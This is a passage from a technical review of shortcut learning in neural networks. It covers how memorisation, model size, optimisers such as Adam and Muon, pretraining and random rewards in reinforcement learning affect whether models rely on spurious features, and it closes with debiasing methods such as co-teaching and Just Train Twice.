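A large private input needs only a small weight to correct the output, so memorising an exception takes less weight as κ grows. But each exception needs its own weight, while a single weight on the core feature corrects all of them. At κ = 30, the core feature overtakes the shortcut once the training set has about 1,900 examples, even if the shortcut is right on 90% of them.

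Bayat and colleagues proved a version of their result for linear classifiers and large training sets. When the input includes random values, the classifier's predictions on new examples almost always follow the shortcut. The theorem requires only that the number of random values be much larger than the logarithm of the number of training examples. This condition looks too weak, because a linear classifier with far fewer weights than exceptions cannot memorise them all.

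### Larger models and minority groups

Models with more parameters can usually memorise more easily, so a model's size might affect how it handles the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested this on CelebA with networks of increasing width. On Waterbirds, they used linear classifiers on increasing numbers of random features computed from a pretrained network's output. In both cases, they weighted the loss so that every group counted equally.

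| Data | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all training data | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models had a lower average error, so the average alone would have hidden the problem. The small models could not memorise the heavily weighted minority examples, so they had to learn a pattern that fitted both groups.

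A large model could also learn the core pattern and memorise the examples that pattern doesn't explain. To find out why it does not, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples, 90% of them from the majority group, with 100 core inputs and 100 shortcut inputs. The core inputs were so noisy that even the best combination of them predicted only 84% of labels correctly, while the shortcut inputs revealed the shortcut's value almost perfectly. To fit every example, a model that used the core inputs had to memorise about 480 of them, but one that used the shortcut had to memorise only the 300 minority examples. The researchers hypothesise that training favours the solution that requires memorising fewer examples.

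The simulations supported this hypothesis. When the majority and minority groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group. Adding enough noise to the shortcut inputs also stopped larger models from doing worse on that group.

The researchers then proved a linear version, in which the classifier has one core input, one shortcut input and many noise inputs. Memorising an example adds a roughly fixed amount to the sum of squared weights. If σ² is the squared length of an example's noise, n_min the number of minority examples and n the number of all examples, then

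- some classifier that ignores the core feature fits everything with squared weights of at most A + B·n_min/σ²
- every classifier that ignores the shortcut and fits everything needs at least C·n/σ²

where A, B and C are constants. With few enough minority examples, the shortcut solution has the smaller weights, and long training favours small weights. The theorem puts the worst-group error of a sufficiently large model at two thirds or more. Weighting the groups equally does not change this, because all such weightings lead to the same classifier once the model can fit every example.

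However, the theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and that the core feature is wrong on at least 16% of examples. The shortcut is then more reliable than the core feature in training, as it is in the simulation, so some of the reliance on it is statistically sensible.

Deleting majority examples is a more direct test, because it reduces the number of examples that a model relying on core features must memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut the larger groups to the size of the smallest, which left 4.6% of the Waterbirds training set and 3.4% of CelebA. After this cut, larger models did better on the worst group, and worst-group error on CelebA fell to 15.1%.

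Later experiments limited the claim about size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained networks without weighting the groups and found that larger ones did no worse on minority examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was about 18% lower for a pretrained 152-layer ResNet than for an 18-layer one. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because Sagawa and colleagues had found that networks of every size did poorly without weighting. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analysed a regression model with two groups and likewise found that more parameters usually improved or stabilised performance on the minority.

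LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that larger pretrained models helped the worst group only with a suitable class-balancing method. When they showed the models the rarer class more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose and then collapsed during long training. They suspect that the models overfitted the few minority examples in that class, which were shown repeatedly. The harm therefore seems to depend less on model size than on whether training leads a model to memorise the minority examples.

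Theory also suggests that fitting every training example has a drawback. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved that, in a simple setting, any classifier that fits all the training data, even by a tiny margin, violates conditions meant to keep its predictions stable when a shortcut changes. A classifier that leaves some examples unfitted can satisfy these conditions.

But the usual way of choosing how tightly to fit the data does not solve the problem. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. They proved that the penalty with the lowest test error on data like the training set lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation. Tuning the penalty on such data therefore leads to more reliance on the shortcut than a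 slightly weaker penalty would.

### Why a perfect core feature may not be enough

Noise in the core feature cannot explain every case of shortcut reliance, since a bird's appearance determines its species whatever the background. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) therefore studies linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature always predicts the label correctly and a linear rule can use it.

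In their simplest task, the core feature equals the label and the shortcut is +1 or −1, so the data consist of four distinct points, however often each occurs. The *max-margin classifier* is the one with the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 in the correct direction. On these four points, it gives the shortcut zero weight.

Real examples also differ in how clearly they show the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier for handwritten digits needs larger weights as the training set grows, probably because a larger set contains more unusual digits that are hard to classify. A small minority group contains fewer such digits, so a classifier can use the core feature to classify the group with smaller weights. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a *geometric skew*.

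For example, suppose the core feature's value is at least 0.2 in the correct direction for every majority example and at least 1 for every minority example. Without the shortcut, the classifier needs a core weight of 5 to give the hardest majority example an output of 1. With the shortcut, a core weight of 1.67 and a shortcut weight of 0.67 are enough, and the sum of squared weights falls from 25 to 3.2. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the shortcut. It will misclassify any new minority example whose core value is below 0.4, even though the core feature has a reliability of 1.

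Nagarajan and colleagues proved general limits on the shortcut's weight. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority by the core feature alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. If the shortcut has size 1, its weight w_s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example, r = 0.2, so w_s must lie between 0.11 and 4. As the minority shrinks, r approaches zero and the lower limit approaches 1. When the minority is as hard to classify as the whole set, r = 1 and the upper limit is zero. The proof covers linear classifiers, but the researchers found similar behaviour in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line added. The ResNet's accuracy dropped by at least 10% when the line's colour no longer matched the class.

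### Why gradient descent is slow to correct itself

Gradient descent begins by learning the shortcut even on the four points, where the max-margin classifier ignores it. This happens because the first step depends on how often each point occurs, and the shortcut agrees with the label in most examples. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect of unequal frequencies a *statistical skew*.

Under the exponential loss e^(−y·f), one can solve this case exactly. If the weights start at zero and t is the number of steps times a small step size, the classifier's output in the correct direction is

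- ln(1 + 2ρ_s·t) on majority examples
- ln(1 + 2(1 − ρ_s)·t) on minority examples

The core weight is half the sum of these outputs, and the shortcut weight is half their difference. The shortcut weight converges to ½·ln(ρ_s/(1 − ρ_s)), while the core weight keeps growing. The shortcut's relative influence therefore fades only because the core weight outgrows it, which takes a very long time.

| Training time t | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight, ρ_s = 0.9 | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight, ρ_s = 0.99 |
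|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Late in training, halving the ratio takes roughly the square of the time already spent. The classifier gets all four points right throughout, so the remaining weight on the shortcut does no harm until the data change. For example, at a ratio of 0.30, a shortcut four times larger than in training would outweigh the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio also shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t on more general tasks without a geometric skew, and that it shrinks more slowly when the shortcut is more reliable.

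They isolated this effect in neural networks by making two copies of every image, one with a shortcut that matched its label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then repeated the matching copies until these were ten times as common as the others. Repetition adds no new examples, so it creates no geometric skew. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the shortcut.

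### Evidence from trained networks

In these calculations the private inputs are known in advance, but in a real network it is difficult to tell whether a correctly classified minority example was memorised or explained. One test is to train with and without the example and compare the probability the network gives its label. Bayat and colleagues estimated this difference on Waterbirds with a method that avoids retraining for every image. The difference was larger for minority images than for majority ones, as expected if the network had memorised them. But rarity could also contribute, because with only 56 waterbirds on land, removing one removes a noticeable share of the evidence for any pattern they have in common.

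*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) looked for the parts of a network that store the exceptions. Disturbing certain units greatly reduced accuracy on minority examples but hardly affected accuracy on majority ones. The paper attributes this to memorisation in those units. However, disturbing units that compute the core feature could have the same effect, since the network would still classify majority examples using the shortcut. Disturbing the same units and measuring accuracy on new minority examples would help to separate the two explanations, because memorised details should be of little use there.

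Random values in the input can protect a learned rule from wrong labels by giving the model something to memorise, provided that using them is harder than learning the rule. In a regression experiment with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues varied only the size of these values. When they were very small, the model learned the true curve and used the random values only to fit the remaining noise, so it predicted new inputs well. When they were ten times larger, the model learned the curve only partly and memorised the rest. Without them, it had to bend the curve to fit the noise, and it predicted new inputs poorly.

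### Counting rules and exceptions in bits

A rule and its exceptions become easier to compare if both have a cost in the same unit. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest complete description of the data. For the labels of N training examples, the expected length is

total cost = bits for the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule

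An example costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the rule gives to its correct label. A rule that is always right and certain costs nothing per example. One that is right with probability ρ costs

H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

Suppose the core feature is always right but takes 500 more bits to describe than a shortcut with ρ_s = 0.95. Encoding the shortcut's exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the core rule gives the shorter total description only when the number of examples, N, exceeds 500/0.29, or roughly 1,700.

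| Training examples | Extra bits for the core rule | Bits for the shortcut's errors | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 143 | Shortcut |
| 1,000 | 500 | 286 | Shortcut |
| 2,000 | 500 | 573 | Core |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2,864 | Core |

Encoding the shortcut's errors takes about as many bits as listing the exceptions. Picking out 50 examples from 1,000 takes about 280 bits, which is fewer than the core rule needs. With twice as many examples, there are twice as many exceptions to list, but the core rule needs the same number of bits.

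A more reliable shortcut takes more data to displace. At ρ_s = 0.99, memorising the shortcut's exceptions takes only 0.08 bits per example, so the core rule displaces it only above about 6,200 examples. Random label errors have a similar effect. If 20% of labels are flipped, the core feature is wrong on 20% of examples and the 0.95 shortcut on 23%. The difference shrinks to 0.056 bits per example, which raises the threshold to about 8,900 examples. Below that size the shortcut has the advantage, even though uniform flips don't change which feature is more reliable.

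Applying this to networks requires an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe a rule. Marty and colleagues estimate this by training networks on increasing amounts of data in which only one feature is informative. They add up how much worse the networks predict each new batch than a fully trained network would. A feature that a network can learn from a few examples therefore takes fewer bits than one that requires thousands.

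This measure may also explain why networks ignored the slabs in the Microsoft experiment with a noisy linear feature. That feature was uninformative on about 4,000 training examples, which could be identified from its values. Those examples take one bit each to encode, or about 4,000 bits in total. If a network trained on the slabs alone does no better than guessing until it has seen more than 4,000 examples, learning the slabs takes more bits than it would save. Nobody appears to have measured how many bits it takes, so this explanation is only a possibility.

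### When less data protects

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was at least 5. They coloured each digit red or green and divided the images into two sets. In one set, digits of 5 or more were red and lower digits were green. The other set reversed the colours. Some versions also had a "watermark", a column of black and white pixels that showed which set an image belonged to.

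In a version without watermarks, 75% of the images came from one set, so colour had a reliability of 0.75, while the digit always indicated the correct label. Networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on the digit when they had more. More data usually helps a network abandon a shortcut in this way.

Another version of the experiment reversed the effect of adding data. The two sets were equally large, so colour alone did not predict the label. 15% of the labels were flipped, giving the digit a reliability of 0.85. The colours followed the flipped labels, so colour and watermark together predicted every training label, including the wrong ones, but a network had to recognise 100 random watermark patterns to use them. Reliance on the digit was highest with an intermediate amount of data and fell when the training set was large enough for networks to learn the watermarks.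 A network that relied on colour and watermark would fail on images with new watermarks.

Suppose all three rules are available in one dataset. The colour rule is right 75% of the time. The digit rule is right 85% of the time but takes 500 more bits to encode. The watermark rule is always right but takes 5,000 more bits than the digit rule. The digit rule then gives the shortest total description between about 2,500 and 8,200 examples. With fewer examples the colour rule does, and with more the watermark rule does. Marty and colleagues tested the two ends of such a range, but in separate datasets.

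They also varied the features and compared the training-set size at which networks switched with the size the theory predicted. Networks stopped using colour at a smaller size when colour was less reliable, and switched to the watermarks at a larger size when there were more patterns to learn. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976, and most pairs were nearly equal.

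The agreement is strong but covers a narrow set of cases. The networks were fully connected with only two hidden layers, and the images were simple. The theory compares rules that use separate features, so it predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks shifted gradually and used both features for a while. The theory also takes each feature's difficulty from training runs on that feature alone, so it predicts which feature the networks will come to use but doesn't explain why one is harder to learn.

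Limiting the size of the training set is also hard to use as a safeguard. It helps only when the reliable feature is simpler than the unreliable one, and finding the right size requires knowing which features the data contain. In Waterbirds, the background is probably the simpler feature, so a smaller training set with the same proportions would make a network more likely to rely on it.

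## How the optimiser and pretraining change feature choice

How hard a feature is to learn depends on the optimiser and any pretraining, as well as the dataset. Two networks trained on the same images can rely on different features because they used different optimisers, or because one had already learned something useful from other data.

### How SGD, Adam and Muon scale their updates

SGD moves each weight by its gradient times a step size h, so a weight with twice the gradient moves twice as far. As a result, the network learns strong features faster early in training.

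Adam, long the default optimiser for large networks, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It changes the weight by

−h · m/√v

At the first step, m is the gradient and √v is its magnitude, so every weight moves by h in a direction set only by the sign of its gradient. Later, a weight whose gradient stays the same keeps moving by about h per step, even if that gradient is tiny. Theorists therefore often study *sign descent*, which uses only the sign of each gradient, as a simplified version of Adam.

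The single-layer classifier from earlier had a large, less reliable feature (α = 4, ρ = 0.75) and a small, reliable one (α = 1, ρ = 0.95). After one step of gradient descent, the ratio of their effects on the output was 8 to 0.9. Sign descent increases both weights by the same amount, so the ratio is 4 to 1. The large feature still has more effect because each feature's size is multiplied by its weight in the output.

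Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the matrix's recent gradients, splits the average into modes by singular value decomposition, sets the strength of each mode (its singular value) to 1 unless it is zero, and recombines the modes. If a gradient has modes of strength 10, 1 and 0.1, SGD moves the weights 100 times as far along the first as along the last, whereas Muon moves them equally far along all three. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that Muon trains networks nearly twice as fast as Adam or SGD.

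*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) calculates learning times for *spectral gradient descent*, a simplified Muon without averaging. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, each layer's weight on a mode grows at a constant rate until the network has learned that mode. The time this takes is proportional to the square root of the mode's final weight. The table applies this result to the four features whose learning times under gradient descent appeared earlier, assuming each forms its own mode. Only times within a column are comparable, because the two methods use different step sizes.

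| Reliability ρ | Size α | Time until half learned, gradient descent | Time until half learned, spectral gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 3.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 6.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 23 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

With even updates, a feature's reliability determines its final weight but not how fast that weight grows. The feature barely better than chance has a smaller final weight, so it takes a third as long to reach it as the feature with ρ = 0.95 does, instead of six times as long.

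Spectral gradient descent, which updates all modes evenly, would also remove a benefit of early stopping. In Lampinen and Ganguli's noisy data, gradient descent learned the strong teacher mode before the weaker noise modes. Spectral gradient descent would finish learning every noise mode before the teacher mode.

Muon can balance only features that belong to different modes. In a linear classifier with a single output, the bird and background features share one mode, so Muon cannot change the balance between them, but sign descent can.

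### Adam and SGD on the same data

*The Rich and the Simple* proves that Adam's scaling can change which features a network learns. In its data, the first input has a different average in each class. The second input is near zero for negative examples and near either +μ or −μ for positive ones, so, like the slabs, it has the same average in both classes. The best decision boundary is bent and uses both inputs.

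The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights. Gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the first input, so the decision boundary is straight. Sign descent turns about half of the units diagonally, so the network uses both inputs. A unit that leans slightly towards +μ responds more to the positive examples near +μ, which pushes it slightly further that way. Under gradient descent, the larger push towards the first input dominates, while sign descent makes the two pushes equal in size.

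The proof assumes unlimited data and a loss that falls linearly as the output improves. In simulations with finite data and an ordinary loss, Adam still produced a more bent boundary, but its accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher.

The difference was larger on the staircase data of Qiu and colleagues. Each input had 50 bits. A staircase of degree 8 determined the label, and one other bit agreed with the label with reliability ρ_s = 0.9. The researchers trained a small three-layer network on 10,000 examples with each optimiser and compared the results at a similar training loss. They measured how well each feature could be decoded, as a correlation. The table gives the SGD value before each arrow and the Adam value after it.

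| Starting weights | Test accuracy | Decoded core feature | Decoded shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard size | 89.6% → 97.9% | 0.51 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.36 |
| Normal, a tenth of that size | 96.1% → 97.8% | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.42 |
| Normal, a hundredth of that size | 95.0% → 98.1% | 0.75 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 0.40 |
| Uniform | 95.6% → 97.3% | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.54 → 0.42 |

The paper's main comparison is the first row, where SGD did worst. SGD's test accuracy there was about what the shortcut alone would achieve on data like the training set. The core feature was easier to decode with Adam than with SGD, by 0.36 in that row and by 0.08 to 0.14 with the other starting weights. Because Adam was ahead every time, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

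Adam also helped on images. In one test, every handwritten 0 had a red patch in the corner and every 1 and 2 had a green patch, and the colours were swapped at test time. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. On Dominoes images with ρ_s = 0.95, retraining the last layer of a ResNet-18 gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.0% after SGD and 84.7% after Adam. Before retraining, these figures were 0.8% and 14.2%, so the network trained with Adam had encoded much more about the objects but still classified mostly by the digits.

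The evidence from standard benchmarks is mixed. In MultiNLI, models judge whether one sentence contradicts another and can use negation words as a shortcut. In CivilComments, they judge whether a comment is toxic and can use mentions of demographic groups as a shortcut.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, SGD | Worst-group accuracy, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
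| MultiNLI | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

Adam's gains over SGD on the two image datasets are within the error bars. The researchers tried several step sizes for Adam on these datasets but used a single one from earlier work for SGD. The gains on text are large, but SGD may simply have trained those models less well. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy across groups was also about 11 points lower.

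### When even learning helps and when it hurts

Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar advantage for Muon on MNIST digits coloured so that each digit had its usual colour 99% of the time. Colour made up the strongest modes in the pixel data, and digit shape made up weaker ones. A network trained with Muon improved early in training on the 1% of examples with unusual colours, while networks trained with comparable versions of gradient descent and sign descent took much longer to improve on them.

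Muon also beat SGD on Dominoes images, MultiNLI and CelebA. It was ahead of Adam early in training on Dominoes images, but Adam caught up, and Adam did better on MultiNLI. Giving minority examples more weight in the loss balanced learning more strongly than Muon did, but this requires knowing which examples are in the minority.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, showed that this advantage can reverse. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST digit, whose position indicated the class, so the digit and the pixel both had a reliability of 1. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs, using the best step size they found for each optimiser. They then tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit.

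The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the network trained with Muon. When the two features disagreed at the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network continued to favour the digit to a similar degree over 100 epochs. A linear decoder could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the optimisers had changed which feature the network used rather than which features could be decoded.

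The researchers then varied the brightness of the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel was dim, but a lower one when it was bright. The results reversed in a similar way when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel, and in those cases Adam also did worse than SGD at low brightness and better at high brightness. These comparisons use the best point in each training run, and finding that point requires test images that lack the pixel or contradict it.

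A linear classifier can show why the result depends on brightness. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut both always predict the label correctly, one is four times as large as the other, and training starts from zero weights. Gradient descent gives the larger feature four times the weight, so it contributes 16 times as much to the output. Sign descent gives both features the same weight, so the larger one contributes only four times as much.

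| Larger feature | Shortcut's share of the output, gradient descent | Shortcut's share of the output, sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 94% | 80% |
| Core feature | 6% | 20% |

Learning features at more even rates therefore reduces reliance on a dominant shortcut but increases reliance on a weak one. In the coloured digits the shortcut was dominant, so evening out the updates helped. A dim pixel is simple, because a single weight can detect it, but weaker than a digit that covers many pixels, so gradient descent's preference for strong features protects the network from this shortcut. The two sets of experiments are consistent if we distinguish a feature's strength from its simplicity, but choosing an optimiser on this basis requires knowing which feature is stronger.

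Learning all parts of a network at the same rate can also favour memorisation when many examples share one rule. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, using 14 of the 49 possible pairings, all of which followed the same rule. With SGD, the network also handled the unseen pairings correctly, whereas with spectral gradient descent it fitted the 14 perfectly but failed on the others. Under SGD, a part of the network that serves all the pairings grows faster than parts that serve only one, because it receives gradient from every pairing. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by equalising the updates.

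A small transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes gave a similar result. It generalised to a step size missing from training when trained with SGD, but not with Muon. However, SGD also failed when the researchers changed the loss, added standard transformer components such as layer normalisation, or made the attention heads smaller. The experiment shows a possible disadvantage of Muon but is weak evidence about language models.

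Ruan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about Muon from larger experiments on ImageNet networks and language models of up to 354 million parameters. Networks trained with Muon were more robust to corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks than those trained with Adam or, in the image experiments, SGD. However, corruption is a form of feature noise, and a network that is robust to blurred or damaged images can still rely on a misleading background.

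It is also unclear how long the differences between optimisers last. In Vasudeva and colleagues' linear model, gradient descent and spectral gradient descent eventually reach the same weights by different paths. When many classifiers fit the training data, the idealised version of Muon can settle on a different one from gradient descent. But practical implementations only approximate Muon's equalising step, using a fixed number of iterations. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) proves that on linear classification problems this approximation leads to the classifier with the largest margin for a given sum of squared weights, which gradient descent also favours. This result describes the end of training, so Muon can still learn features more evenly before then.

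### What pretraining changes

Pretraining changes the availability of features before a network is trained on the task. If the network has already learned to recognise birds, a few labelled examples may be enough to connect birds with the labels, whereas learning to recognise birds from scratch would take far more.

In the previous section, the core feature took 500 more bits to describe than the shortcut. Suppose pretraining reduces this difference to 50 bits. The table gives rough estimates of how much data is needed before the core feature gives the shorter total description.

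| Extra bits for the core feature | Reliability of the shortcut ρ_s | Training examples needed | Minority examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 1,700 | 87 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 6,200 | 62 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 175 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 620 | 6 |

The number of minority examples needed depends mostly on the difference in difficulty between the features. Raising the shortcut's reliability from 0.95 to 0.99 more than triples the number of training examples needed but slightly reduces the number of minority examples among them, because each takes more bits to memorise when they are rarer. After suitable pretraining, fewer than ten disambiguating examples could be enough. Gradient descent may not find the shortest description, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but are not predictions for a particular model.

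Research on language models supports the same trade-off. Lovering and colleagues (2021) studied *extractability*, which is how easily a probe can read a feature from a pretrained model's activations. They found that extractability and the evidence available during fine-tuning together predict how much a feature influences the model's decisions, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). That paper found a similar preference for extractable features when fine-tuning used rewards instead of labels. A model therefore needs more examples in which the shortcut fails before it relies on a core feature that is hard to extract.

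Pretraining doesn't always help, because it can also make the shortcut easier to extract. *Think Twice* (2023) measured how much question-answering models relied on biased features of their training data. Models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied on these features less after fine-tuning, with exceptions such as RoBERTa-Large on one of the biases. The paper suggests that even more pretraining might lead a model to solve an easier version of the task. For example, a model that recognises names well could answer a "who" question by picking out a name without working out what the question means.

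*Think Twice* also found that models can become more accurate on unfamiliar data without relying less on shortcuts. Even models trained directly on those datasets relied on the biased features more than people did. A pretrained model may gain accuracy by learning another shortcut that works on both the training data and the unfamiliar data.

Similar preferences appear when a language model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave models examples that two different features could explain, then tested which feature they used. For instance, if every positive film review in a prompt has the label 1 and every negative restaurant review has the label 0, the label could stand for sentiment or topic. Written instructions were one way to steer the choice, and they worked particularly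 well on models trained to follow instructions. An instruction can therefore replace a disambiguating example if the model already knows the feature it describes. Extractability is hard to apply here, according to the paper, because it was designed to predict the effects of fine-tuning.

### Random and incorrect rewards

If a pretrained model already has a useful ability, further training may bring it out even when the supervision is poor. Experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provide an extreme example. Here, a model writes several answers to a question, such as a maths problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes answers with above-average reward for that question more likely and those with below-average reward less likely.

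Shao and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with random or wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math, a language model specialised in mathematics, still became substantially more accurate, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such reward schemes:

- *Random* rewards are 1 or 0 with a fixed probability, whatever the answer. The paper uses 0.5.
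- *Inverted* rewards give 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones.
- *Majority-vote-incorrect* rewards take the model's most common answer to a question when that answer is wrong, and give 1 to answers that match it.

Random rewards contain less information than the noisy MNIST labels discussed earlier, where the correct digit was still the most common label. With coin-flip rewards, a correct answer is no more likely than a wrong one to score above average. The model cannot learn from these rewards which answers are right, so any lasting improvement must come from the model itself or from the training algorithm.

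The training algorithm can contribute through *clipping*, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Let r be the new probability of a token (a word or part of a word) divided by its old probability, and A the relative reward of the answer that contains it. The algorithm maximises

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip replaces r with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If A is equally likely to be +a or −a, the average is

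−(a/2) · |r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)|

This is zero while r stays within the limits and negative outside them, so the algorithm tends to undo large changes. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15 is pushed back down. A token with an old probability of 0.90 can never exceed the upper limit, because that would require a probability above 1.08. Tokens this likely can therefore only be pushed back up, which may gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. The calculation is simplified because in real training r also depends on the rewards.

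Making a model use its usual method more often improves accuracy only if that method is better than the alternatives. Suppose a model solves problems by two methods, one right 70% of the time and the other 40%. If it uses the better method for 60% of problems, its accuracy is 58%. Raising that share to 90% increases accuracy to 67%, although neither method has improved. If the model instead starts by using the worse method for 60% of problems, raising that share to 90% reduces accuracy from 52% to 43%. Random rewards could therefore help one model and harm another.

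*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also links clipping to the *entropy* of the model's outputs, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability across them. It concludes that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change this entropy. But according to the paper, low entropy can accompany poor solutions and doesn't replace informative rewards.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that this contamination makes the reported gains unreliable. If a model has memorised an answer but seldom produces it, training can make it do so more often without improving its reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used datasets that are not among the training sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, so its authors believe its results are free of contamination. But the published list may be incomplete, and copies of a problem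 can appear under other names.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines the model's internals and attributes the gains to particular layers that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. To choose questions for these tests, it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of the conclusion, because a model that had started to reason better would also get some questions right for the first time. Problems written after pretraining would be a cleaner test, since the model could not have memorised their answers.

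Both explanations imply that training drew out something the model already had, either a better method of solving problems or memorised answers. Only the method would also work on new problems. The method corresponds to a core feature and the memorised answers to a shortcut. Both were available after pretraining, and accuracy on the old problems cannot distinguish them.

Correct rewards can also raise accuracy by getting a model to use abilities it already has. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control, because only the improvement beyond it depends on information in the rewards. Even that improvement may not be new learning, since correct rewards also help a model choose among methods it can already use. Success on new problems that the original model failed to solve in many attempts would be stronger evidence of new learning.

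## Methods that use learning order to find or remove shortcuts

A few epochs into training, a high loss on an example means that the features learned so far do not predict its label. Label-noise methods treat such an example as probably mislabelled and drop it or reduce its weight, while debiasing methods treat it as a probable exception to a shortcut and increase its weight. Each approach is reasonable if the dataset has only the problem it targets.

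### Dropping high-loss examples

*Small-loss selection* trains a network only on the examples with the lowest loss, because networks usually fit clean labels before wrong ones. A well-known version is co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains two networks with different starting weights:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example in a batch.
2. Each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
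3. Each network then updates its weights using its partner's picks, so it is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.
4. The share of examples kept starts at 100% and falls to about 1 − η during the first epochs, before the networks have memorised many wrong labels.

The last step requires an estimate of the noise rate η. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a weakness of small-loss methods, which also tend to misjudge correctly labelled examples near the decision boundary. It instead keeps a compressed history of each example's predictions in four stages. It accepts a label as clean if the loss falls from each stage to the next and two differently altered copies of the image get the same predictions throughout. If the loss falls but the predictions differ, it treats the example as a boundary case and uses a more forgiving loss. If the loss does not fall steadily,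 it ignores the label.

This approach needs no estimate of η, but a shortcut could still make minority examples hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones. The loss on a minority example starts at about 0.69, rises as the network learns the shortcut, and falls only when the network learns the core feature or memorises the example. The loss on a mislabelled example can rise and fall in the same way.

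### Giving high-loss examples more weight

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the simplest debiasing method of this kind:

1. Train an ordinary network for a few epochs and stop.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on the full training set, with each collected example repeated λ times.

If the first network has learned only the shortcut, the collected examples are the minority examples, where the shortcut fails, so repeating them makes the shortcut less reliable. SPARE (2023) also starts from a network early in training, but it sorts the examples into groups and gives smaller groups more weight.

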